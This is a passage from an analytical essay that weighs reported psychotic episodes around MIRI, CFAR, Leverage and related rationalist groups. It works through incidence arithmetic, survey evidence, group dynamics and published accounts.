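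PhoenixFriend's cases are much less certain than Taylor's. Taylor accepted them as new cases and thought they confirmed that people avoid admitting to a psychotic break. A commenter replied that nobody else had confirmed that these cases existed or had a close connection to MIRI or CFAR, and was "betting on skeptical". Alexander's interviews did not settle the matter because he published no total. The safest figure is therefore five, or four excluding the person who went to jail.

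### Who counts as "around" MIRI and CFAR

The answer depends heavily on how large a group is counted, as Sabien's reply to PhoenixFriend shows. CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time for its workshops, month after month, so a great many people had worked with it in some capacity. Sabien thought PhoenixFriend might mean four "out of the 500 people closest to both orgs". He couldn't think of any among the people who had worked with him for more than 20 hours during his three years at CFAR.

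Alexander accused Taylor of equivocating because she admitted that some of the people she counted had never worked for MIRI or CFAR, but still placed them in the same social circle. However, she had been open about this difficulty, and two of the people she counted, including herself, had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

The community can also be defined to include far more than 500 people. In the discussion under Lopez's 2025 post, Salamon estimated that the Bay Area's "rationalist-adjacent" community had several thousand members. She believed that many of the worst mental health crises had happened at its edges, in group houses where most people had no job to give them stability. A rate that includes those crises also has to include the healthy people at the edges.

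### Prevalence and incidence

Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at a given time or at any point in their lives. Incidence is the rate at which new cases appear. Researchers usually express incidence per 100,000 person-years, and a person-year is one person followed for one year.

The crises Taylor described happened within about three years, so the right comparison is incidence, the rate of new cases over a period. Lifetime prevalence can give a very different impression. By one estimate, about 3 percent of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, which would be 15 people in a group of 500.

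The most useful published rates come from *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, which counted people who came to mental health services with a first episode of psychosis. The rate was highest at ages 18 to 24, at 61.0 per 100,000 person-years for men and 27.0 for women. A group that was two-thirds men, roughly the mix in the effective altruism movement in 2018, would have a combined rate of 49.7.

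### Four cases among 500 people

If 500 people belonged to the circle for three years, that makes 1,500 person-years. At an annual rate of 50 per 100,000 people, one would expect 0.75 first episodes.

If the cases are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* cases as e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where *m* is the expected number. For *m* = 0.75, the chance is 47.2 percent for no cases, 35.4 percent for one, 13.3 percent for two and 3.3 percent for three, which leaves about 0.7 percent for four or more.

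So four cases would be quite surprising if the group were an ordinary one. But the result changes a great deal with the size of the circle and the underlying rate:

| People in the circle | First episodes expected in three years | Chance of four or more | Chance at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.6% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 4.5 | 66% | More than 99.9% |

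The low probabilities in the first row don't apply to Taylor's count, because a circle of 100 might cover little more than the people who worked at MIRI or CFAR, and not all four of her cases did. A smaller circle makes a given number of cases less likely, but it also leaves some of her cases out. If only the two people with significant time at MIRI belong in the circle of 100, the chance of two or more cases is about 1 percent, or 7.5 percent at triple the rate. Those figures are close to the result for four cases among 500.

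PhoenixFriend's report would make a large difference if it were true. Even at triple the ordinary rate, there would be only about a 0.8 percent chance of seven cases among 500 people in three years. But the surviving passages of the comment give no dates, so the episodes it describes may have spanned more than three years.

The result depends less on the base rate than on which circle of people is counted. A group of 500 young men would have a 1.4 percent chance of four or more cases. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found 31.2 new cases per 100,000 person-years in a rural part of eastern England, which would lower the chance to about 0.14 percent. The EU-GEI study found that the overall rate varied tenfold between places, from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 61.4 in southeast London. Neither study covered California.

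### Drawing the boundary afterward

The calculation assumes that somebody chose the group and the three-year period before knowing about the cases, but Taylor began with people she knew had fallen ill, and commenters then argued about which group they belonged to. Choosing a group this way can make an ordinary number of cases look unusually high.

The probability depends as much on the period chosen as on which people are counted. If all four cases had happened in a single year, the chance would be about 1 in 7,500. Over ten years it would be 24 percent, but one would then have to include anyone else who fell ill during the decade.

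Even a fair calculation for one group doesn't account for the groups nobody wrote about. There are thousands of companies, university departments and churches with about 500 members. At the ordinary rate, around seven in every 1,000 of them would have four or more first episodes of psychosis in a given three-year period by chance. If MIRI had been one of the groups with fewer cases, Taylor's essay might never have drawn attention to psychosis.

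A small probability would also not show what caused the crises. It would be evidence against these being unrelated cases in an ordinary population, but the population might be unusual or the cases might be related, as Alexander and Vassar both thought. If one person's crisis can help bring on another's, several cases are more likely to occur together than the formula implies.

### Why the expected rate may have been higher

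The rationalist community would probably have had more psychosis than average even if MIRI and CFAR had done nothing wrong. Alexander found another risk factor in everyone he interviewed about the episodes. Brennan describes an implicit promise in Yudkowsky's Sequences that people who learn to think better can solve all their problems. Such a promise will naturally appeal to people who already have serious problems. A participant in the 2025 discussion, who runs events for the community, suspected that people willing to reject widely held beliefs were also less psychologically stable on average. This participant thought psychosis was more common than usual but admitted not knowing the rates.

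An employee of MIRI or CFAR offered another explanation in 2021, writing that most of the people Taylor described were transgender and that mental illness is very common among transgender people. Taylor said that three of the five she knew about were transgender, and thought that PhoenixFriend's cases probably didn't fit the pattern. This may explain part of the excess, but a high rate of mental illness in general isn't enough to work out how much higher the rate of psychosis should be.

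Published rates for first episodes also leave out relapses. A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, thought more than half of people who have a psychotic episode have had one before. Taylor didn't say whether all her cases were first episodes. If some were relapses, the expected number should perhaps be doubled, which makes the column for triple the rate look less implausible.

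The evidence on drugs is more mixed. Cannabis and some other drugs can trigger psychosis in people prone to it. But in a survey of 130,152 Americans, nearly 22,000 of whom had tried psychedelics, having used them was not significantly linked to worse mental health. This is reassuring about the typical user, but it is much weaker evidence about someone with a history of psychosis who takes a large dose while trying to repair their own mind.

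But 50 per 100,000 may be too high, because the rate for men falls steeply after 24 and many people at MIRI and CFAR were older than that. The true number of cases is larger than Taylor's count, because she counted only people who ended up in a hospital or jail, and stigma leads people to hide psychosis.

Gossip can also make breakdowns seem more common than they are. One commenter thought there was much more reported psychosis among rationalists than among computer science graduate students. Another answered that rationalists belong to an unusually large and talkative network, in which people hear about a stranger's breakdown from four years ago. Lopez compared the community with a childhood Mormon congregation in which Lopez knew of only one case. Such congregations typically have 200 to 500 members. At the rate from rural England, a group that size would have about 0.6 to 1.6 first episodes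 in ten years, so one case is roughly what one would expect.

### CFAR's workshop figures

Salamon's figures from 2025 come closest to a proper comparison. About 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of at least four and a half days. She knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes at an event or soon after, one in the early years and one around 2018. Both people had probably had a milder episode before. The first had become ill a couple of years earlier, after reading the Sequences. The second had tried cannabis at the workshop during an exercise in leaving one's comfort zone. Another participant had provided it without the staff's knowledge.

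If "shortly afterward" means within a month, 1,800 people contribute 150 person-years, in which one would expect only 0.075 first episodes. Her count of two is far above that, but it includes mania and relapses, which the published rate does not, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

She also used people CFAR had accepted but who hadn't yet attended as a comparison group. She knew of one episode among them, in a person who canceled and gave mania or psychosis as the reason. Two cases against one is too small a difference to show that the workshops caused harm. The case in the comparison group may be a sign that people who sign up for such workshops are already at higher risk, but it is only one person. CFAR would also have been less likely to hear about an illness in someone who simply didn't show up.

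### Surveys of rationalists and effective altruists

No survey so far settles whether psychosis was unusually common around MIRI and CFAR. Existing surveys mostly cover depression, anxiety and other common conditions, and they sampled readers and members around the world, not just people around the two organizations.

A 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and related communities received 3,083 responses. Autism, attention deficit disorder and depression were clearly more common among respondents than in the general population. The survey also covered schizophrenia but found no clear excess. This is weak evidence against a very high rate of schizophrenia among readers in general, but people who are seriously ill may not fill in long questionnaires.

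Danica Willbanks surveyed 303 effective altruists in 2018. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* reports that 45 percent had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, compared with no more than about 25 percent of the population in any country considered. The comparison is rough, because country figures usually count people who are ill in a given year, not everyone who has ever had a diagnosis. The analysis also could not establish whether the movement or the survey attracted people with mental disorders. People who were more involved in the movement tended to have slightly better mental health, but the difference was not statistically significant and could have arisen because people who became ill had left.

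A follow-up, *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, analyzed 352 responses from the year Taylor's essays appeared. Its designers wanted to learn about the experiences of people who were struggling, and did not try to measure how many such people there were.

In *Do People Like Their Mental Health Care?*, Alexander reported on a larger sample, about 5,000 readers of his blog who had rated their treatment. Among those who had seen a psychiatrist or therapist, 7 percent had at some point been admitted to a psychiatric hospital involuntarily. This figure covers a whole lifetime and any diagnosis, and it leaves out readers who never sought treatment, so it can't be compared with Taylor's four cases in three years.

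A useful study would start with a list of everyone who worked at MIRI or CFAR, or attended their longer events, between two fixed dates. Researchers would then ask each person in confidence about psychotic episodes before, during and after that period. The staff email addresses that Salamon offered in 2021 could have supplied part of the list, but a study of CFAR's staff alone would include too few people to detect anything except a huge increase in psychosis.

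## What the cases share: stakes, secrecy and social closeness

No survey can yet show whether life around MIRI and CFAR made psychosis more likely, so the best evidence about causes comes from comparing the groups in which people came to harm. Most entries below rest on reports from members and former members, and the people involved still dispute some of them.

| | Taylor at MIRI | CFAR staff | Vassar's circle | Ziz's group | Leverage |
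|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Human extinction from AI, perhaps within 20 years | The same danger, with everyday tasks presented as helping to prevent it | A corrupt society and failing institutions | The fate of all sentient life | A plan to save the world under a supposedly historic philosopher |
| Secrecy | Colleagues' projects, forecasts, some mathematics | Few formal rules, but Salamon withheld information | No known rules | Promises of silence about "infohazards" | Research groups hid work from each other; exit agreement |
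| Overlap with friendship and housing | Most friends in the community | Intimate circling and debugging with colleagues | A network of friends | Shared boats and trucks | Work, housing, meals and romance in one group |
| Power over the person | Employer | Managers who debugged some staff | Reputation and persuasion; alleged threats | Ziz's moral authority, in dispute | Trainers and leaders who controlled pay, rooms and visas |
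| Drugs or sleep loss | Psychedelic trip and three sleepless nights, months after leaving | Some private psychedelic use | Vassar recommended psychedelics to at least one friend | Attempts to sleep with half the brain | Very long hours, panic attacks, some psychedelic use |
| Outcome | Psychosis, hospital, long depression | Lasting harm to some; one early staff member left for a mental institution | Several friends became psychotic; Alexander withdrew his claim that Vassar caused it | Two suicides that Taylor associates with the group; six violent deaths linked to it | Trauma symptoms; psychosis in dispute |

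The five cases are connected. Taylor worked at MIRI, talked a lot with Vassar and knew Ziz. Three of the four people arrested at the 2019 protest had attended a CFAR workshop. Ideas, habits and distress could easily spread from one group to another.

The stakes seemed enormous in almost every group, but they didn't always involve AI. According to Laurenson, most of Leverage's researchers decided early on that nobody could work on AI safely, and turned to other things. Some of them still came to feel they were the most important people who had ever lived. The groups differed more in secrecy, housing and power over members. Leverage had a great deal of all three, while Vassar's influence came mostly from his reputation.

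### How the three conditions could combine

Taylor's essays and the ten interviews in Brennan's 2025 study of rationalist groups suggest one way stakes, secrecy and closeness could reinforce each other.

The first feature the cases share is high stakes. Suppose a researcher believes that a careless blog post has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, not counting future generations, so publishing the post looks worse than almost any crime. The same arithmetic applies to a conversation or a day off if the researcher can imagine how it might lead to catastrophe. Taylor writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she spent over a year in a place that encouraged her to take this sort of possibility seriously. She asks whether it is any surprise that she then came to believe she could destroy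 everything through "subtle mental movements". One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew Ziz's group, said that giving every action great meaning is empowering but also "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person".

The weak point in the researcher's calculation is the one-in-a-million figure, which is a guess. A well-informed outsider might say it was a thousand times too high, but someone who must not discuss the danger can't ask, and has only their own anxiety to judge the guess by. Secrecy had a similar effect on whole teams at Leverage. Its research groups hid their work even from each other, so the healthier groups couldn't act as a check on the others, some of which became paranoid about sabotage.

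That leaves the people who already know the secret, who may also be the researcher's boss, housemates and closest friends. Doubting the group's beliefs in front of them puts all those relationships at risk. By Taylor's account, Salamon once complained that Vassar was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and worried that the community would no longer agree on who its leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar only ever lowered people's opinions. Either way, Taylor learned that a leader had noticed and disliked a colleague privately losing respect for Yudkowsky. Taylor also suspects that MIRI would not have hired her if she had trusted her own judgment over an organization's.

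Fear and guilt can then keep a person awake, and a tired person reasons badly and may mistake a friend's concern for a threat. This fits Taylor's last week before the hospital quite well. But the mechanism doesn't explain how guilt turns into psychosis without another factor, such as a drug, several sleepless nights or an existing vulnerability.

### Why most people stayed well

Everyone who worked at MIRI in 2017 lived with high stakes, secrecy and some social closeness, but most did not have a psychotic break. If these conditions do cause psychotic breaks, something must have protected the others.

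Part of the answer may be that they believed less. Orthonormal, for example, never fully accepted the leaders' timelines and could still do the job. Some people may also have felt freer to disagree. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people often come out of the same organization with very different experiences. She thought a major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

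For example, in 2018 a subgroup at Leverage told one of its members that he was unknowingly passing on harmful mental "objects" and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup. He could do this fairly easily, but some of his colleagues lived in rooms that Leverage's leaders controlled, and those from abroad held visas that depended on their jobs.

The same technique also seems to have affected insiders and outsiders differently. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* reports that some people from outside Leverage had "charting" sessions with a coach from its sister organization and found them very helpful. Some people who did a lot of charting inside Leverage said it left them with dissociation and a sense of fragmentation that they struggled to reverse. Living and working with the coach may have made the sessions more dangerous, but insiders also did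 far more charting, which could explain the difference on its own.

Mike Blume's story is the best counterexample to a simple version of the mechanism. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He thought nobody could live that way forever, but he learned to program, got better, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity. His housemates gave him ordinary things to do, and he could tell whether he was succeeding at them.

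People outside the scene also cope with these conditions. The crew of a nuclear submarine live in close quarters, keep secrets and look after weapons that could kill millions. But each sailor has a defined job, and others are responsible for the rest. Taylor came to see the entire problem of AI safety as hers alone to solve. Unlimited personal responsibility may therefore be more harmful than high stakes themselves.

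The timing is a weaker test. MIRI became more secretive after Taylor left, so if secrecy mattered most, its staff should have suffered more in the following years. Taylor knew of at least two former employees who became psychotic without much contact with Vassar or Ziz, but she didn't say when they had worked there. The mechanism explains guilt, fear and silence better than psychosis, for which it is at most one of several risk factors.

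### The dispute over the comparison with Leverage

Taylor claimed that most of what people found bad about Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She supported this by looking for parallels between Curzi's essay and her own life. In one striking example, she had asked a CFAR instructor in 2016 or 2017 whether people there, like Curzi's colleagues, were meant to improve themselves psychologically until they became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later clarified that some people did have this plan, but that others at CFAR were usually free not to change themselves.

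Several people also told Taylor that humanity would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. She admitted that she had never heard anyone rank him above Kant, as Curzi's supervisor had ranked Anders. Her calendar at MIRI was also not absurdly full.

In her first comment, Salamon said that Taylor's essay "speaks for me". Because she had led CFAR, many readers took this as a confession that CFAR had been about as bad as Leverage. Her former colleague Eli Tyre was frustrated, because she had agreed with him before the essay appeared that the specific harms were much greater at Leverage. He asked her to say so publicly.

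Tyre at first called Leverage "an order of magnitude worse", then changed this to "substantially worse" because a multiple means little without a unit. He did estimate that superiors at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging their subordinates. He also thought that MIRI's story about the world was more urgent than Leverage's because of its timelines, and that the overall pressure at the two might have been similar.

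A second colleague listed other differences. Neither MIRI nor CFAR asked departing staff to promise not to speak badly of it, the colleague said, and CFAR's staff criticized it more often than they praised it. As far as the colleague knew, no leader of either organization had slept with a subordinate. A critic replied that CFAR's hierarchy was so unclear that outsiders could hardly tell who was subordinate to whom, but the colleague knew of no borderline cases. At Leverage, by contrast, Anders had relationships with people who worked for him. In 2018 an employee he was involved with discovered that he had secretly started another relationship with a coworker. Anders told Laurenson it was "the worst thing I've done".

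Salamon accepted that her comment had misled people and agreed with most of the second colleague's list. She guessed that debugging had done about a tenth as much damage per person to CFAR's early staff as to people in the part of Leverage near Curzi in 2018 and 2019. She also thought an ordinary American would be at least ten times more horrified watching the daily life of a random member of Leverage's psychology team in those years than watching that of a random MIRI or CFAR employee.

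Salamon's figure of a tenth covers only one kind of harm, compares CFAR's worse years with Leverage's worst part, and has no data behind it. An average of a tenth could mean that everyone at CFAR suffered a little or that a few people suffered a lot. Salamon evidently meant something closer to the latter, since she believed that debugging had done most of the staff little or no harm. The low average would be little comfort to those few, but the uneven harm would explain why their colleagues found the comparison so unfair.

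Aella, a good friend of Curzi who had lived with her for the four months before Curzi's essay came out, objected to Taylor's essay for other reasons. She thought Taylor had matched the symptoms but missed what made Leverage so damaging. For example, Aella said Curzi's point about one person's psychotic break was that Leverage had treated it as an achievement, not simply that it had happened. She also felt the comparison diminished what Curzi had been through. Another commenter was annoyed that Taylor said she didn't want to discuss which group was worse and then compared them in every section.

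The timing also drew attention away from Curzi's essay about Leverage. Within days Taylor's essay had more than three times as many comments, and for a while people stopped commenting on Curzi's altogether. Salamon talked to a couple of people who had been thinking of writing about Leverage but had been distracted by the new dispute. One commenter suggested the reason was that far more people had some experience of CFAR, while others thought Leverage was harder to talk about. The commenter from the shared house had broken a promise of secrecy to ask an outsider whether what they were being told made sense, and had lost a friend over it.

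Taylor was right that similar pressures existed in both places, and Salamon's later admissions about debugging support her. But "most of what was considered bad" is too strong, because some of the parallels are only partial. By her account, MIRI once pressed members to sign a nondisclosure agreement during a legal dispute, and she heard that one person who had attended CFAR events feared that someone had implanted a demon in them. But she doesn't describe a leader having relationships with employees, or teams whose members avoided each other for fear of catching harmful objects, which were both a large part of what shocked people about Leverage.

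### Did Leverage handle strange beliefs better?

Taylor thought that Leverage had done better than MIRI and CFAR in one respect, which was that people there could talk fairly openly about whether one mind might subtly influence another. Around MIRI and CFAR, she said, people discussed this covertly and called others crazy for believing it. She thought that the people who worried about it most therefore ended up alone, became more severely ill and needed hospital care. She acknowledged that Leverage had large problems with these discussions and had treated its theories as too real.

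Her conclusion assumed that no psychosis at Leverage had led to hospital or jail. Laurenson later found little evidence of psychotic breaks there. The person Curzi was most likely referring to denied having had one and said their strange way of talking was normal in the group. Their boss remembered them doing their job as usual. But a reader of Laurenson's history replied on the EA Forum that several people at Leverage clearly had what the reader would call psychotic breaks.

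Even if Laurenson is right, a lack of hospital admissions is poor evidence of good care. In July 2018 a Leverage researcher called a meeting about the safety of bodywork, and colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis, rashes, ringing in the ears and a dislike of being touched. She recommended slowing down. She says Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment, while he says he thought her friends were trying to monopolize the technique. Another researcher had catatonic episodes that year, for the first time in years. Leverage also looked after members in crisis itself, just as it handled their meals and mail. A group that keeps very distressed people at home will send fewer of them to hospitals, even if just as many fall ill.

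Another possible explanation draws on Alexander's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, which argues that most people believe what their friends believe, so a strange idea can take hold in a large group of healthy people. Someone whose friends all report demon attacks at church every Sunday may believe in demons and function perfectly well. If so, a researcher at Leverage who feared demons was often following the local consensus, while someone who developed the same fear alone in Berkeley was more likely to be ill. The two groups would then have different rates of hospital admission even if neither had handled the belief better.

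Open discussion also helped the fear spread. Once some members believed that harmful objects were contagious, they began avoiding each other, and one developed something like an epidemiological model of how the objects passed between people. Taylor has a good point that telling frightened people they are crazy isolates them further. But a friend can take someone's fear seriously without accepting the explanation for it, and many people at Leverage accepted the explanation.

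### Brennan's study of rationalist groups

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, two of which ended up dealing with demons. Besides Leverage and Ziz's group, the study's main example is Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, the abusive man in CFAR's circle, drew many of the group's ideas from a roleplaying game about magicians.

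Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their group's beliefs had themselves done the damage, whereas academics often treat such beliefs as excuses for control that really comes from threats, exhaustion or isolation. One former member of Black Lotus considered the leader's teaching that everybody was selfish and self-deceiving more harmful than the group's sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. It took the member a long time to trust people again.

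Several interviewees considered consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, especially risky. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once his depression lifted, and that curing him was therefore worth almost any sacrifice. This is the same reasoning as in the blog post, applied to one man instead of the human race. People who accept that the benefit is so large will find it hard to object to the sacrifices made for it.

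The answers to a question about daily life struck Brennan most. People from troubled groups described ten-hour conversations about each other's motives, including whether eating the last chip meant future betrayal. People from healthier groups remembered learning to drive, writing posts and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. The same pattern appeared inside Leverage, where a team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal while teams that spent their days debugging each other did not. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they work on something in the outside world that can visibly fail.

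This is a useful rule, but cause and effect may run both ways, since people who are already falling out have more reason to talk for ten hours about their feelings. Brennan also knows many of the people involved, and ten interviews can't show how common such groups are. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are just "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people, not more dysfunctional overall.

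Although psychology was CFAR's main business, Brennan points out that it tested most techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time, dropped those that didn't seem to help, and held no eight-hour debugging sessions. This describes CFAR's treatment of visitors better than its treatment of staff, some of whom had debugging forced on them. If Brennan's rule is right, CFAR's staff should have been in more danger than its customers, which agrees with Salamon's account.

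MIRI fits this pattern less easily. Its researchers spent their days on mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. But in the evenings, Taylor and her friends spent much of their time debugging each other, and her crisis began after she left the job, when she tried to repair her own mind. She later drew a similar lesson, recommending that groups like these spend less time on psychology and more on sociology, which deals with things people can measure.

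Taylor told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts don't always think for themselves: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Leverage's staff had tried to guard against this by repeatedly watching a video called "How to Start a Cult" and a documentary about a man who pretended to be a guru. Knowing the warning signs evidently wasn't enough. Brennan's advice is more demanding and includes keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having several friends outside the community.

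### Salamon's "narrative pyramid schemes"

According to Tyre, Salamon suggested before Taylor's essay came out that "narrative pyramid schemes" had been accelerating in several organizations and had collapsed at about the same time. A financial pyramid scheme pays its early members with money from later ones. Similarly, an organization might keep its staff motivated with a story about saving the world, and point to new recruits and donors as evidence for the story, without ever achieving what it promised.

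Some evidence supports this. Salamon motivated CFAR's staff with such stories, and CFAR found recruits for MIRI. Leverage, MIRI's main research effort and CFAR's workshops all stopped in 2019 or 2020. But MIRI's research could have failed for purely technical reasons, and the pandemic interrupted CFAR's workshops. Taylor also fell ill in 2017, while the story was still gaining strength, so a sudden loss of faith across the scene can't explain her case.

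Taylor doesn't object to ambitious stories as such. She thinks people sometimes have to attempt hard things, and that a small group with honest standards can have a large effect, as the founders of quantum mechanics did. She considers her own work rare and important. She thinks the danger comes when a group claims to be special but is careless with the truth, because it is then asking for more money and control than it can use well.

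### Ordinary high-pressure work

Taylor also argued that ordinary companies damage people and that San Francisco startups regularly develop cult-like habits. Salamon largely agreed. She guessed that the average workplace does more than a tenth as much damage to most employees' basic human capacities as Leverage did in its worst years, and she made the same guess about CFAR. If she is right, CFAR was not unusual, but only because ordinary jobs are much worse than people think. A commenter called the claim extreme and unsupported, noting that Salamon had spent more than ten years mostly among people close to CFAR and that most workplaces seem fine to the people in them.

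A less dramatic version of the argument appeared on the EA Forum in 2026, where a writer described a survey of 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. In the survey, 68 percent had trouble switching off from work, 60 percent felt like impostors, 56 percent felt guilty, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

A commenter compared these figures with early careers in academia. In one international survey, 51 percent of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and in an Australian study 42 percent of doctoral students often felt like impostors. The commenter thought it was "flattering" to blame the distress on the special burden of preventing extinction. A more ordinary explanation is that AI safety has the same long hours, weak boundaries and competition for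 status that are common in academia.

Another participant replied that academics have low pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. The first commenter answered that much of this money goes to short fellowships. In one group of 18 former fellows, 17 percent were unemployed five months after their extended program ended, and about as many had jobs at established organizations.

The comparison with academia is a useful warning against blaming extreme stakes whenever someone who works on AI is unhappy. But the surveys used different questions and covered different people, and those with problems to report were probably more likely to join the sample of 80. Taylor also had a well-paid job at MIRI, so insecurity was not her main difficulty. A third person in the discussion thought that people's belief in high stakes both causes their stress and motivates them to work so hard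 on AI safety. The ordinary explanation therefore accounts well for exhaustion and self-doubt, but much less well for someone's belief that her thoughts might destroy the world.

Laurenson thinks most of the dramatic events at Leverage could also have had mundane causes, such as people living together, having overlapping romances with colleagues and acting as each other's therapists. This explanation doesn't depend on demons or on the group's plan to save the world. The plan may have mattered mainly because it gave people a reason to stay. Several former members told her they exhausted themselves and took psychological risks because they cared about each other and wanted the organization to survive.

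### Later press accounts

The story reached a wider public in March 2023, when Bloomberg published a long article about the community. The article appeared a few months after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, and presented the movement's problems as going beyond him. It also included allegations of abuse in rationalist communities, which members began discussing on the EA Forum the next day. Those allegations are serious, but they concern a different kind of harm from psychosis, and readers who see the two described together may take each as evidence for the other.

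*The Rationality Trap* (Weiss-Blatt, 2025), an essay in the newsletter *AI Panic*, returned to Taylor's case. It opens with Taylor joining MIRI in August 2015 and having a psychotic break two years later, then quotes Taylor's belief that she was intrinsically evil. These facts are correct, but the opening leaves out that Taylor had left MIRI before the break, and that a psychedelic trip and three sleepless nights came just before the hallucinations. Readers who have only the two dates will naturally infer that the job caused the illness.

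Weiss-Blatt also calls Yudkowsky the community's leader, while Brennan describes him as distant from its organizations and not much interested in directing anyone. Both descriptions are partly true, because a writer can have great authority over what people believe without managing their lives. This matters when assigning responsibility, because Yudkowsky's ideas about the stakes reached all five groups in some form, but other people usually decided on debugging, shared housing and exit agreements.
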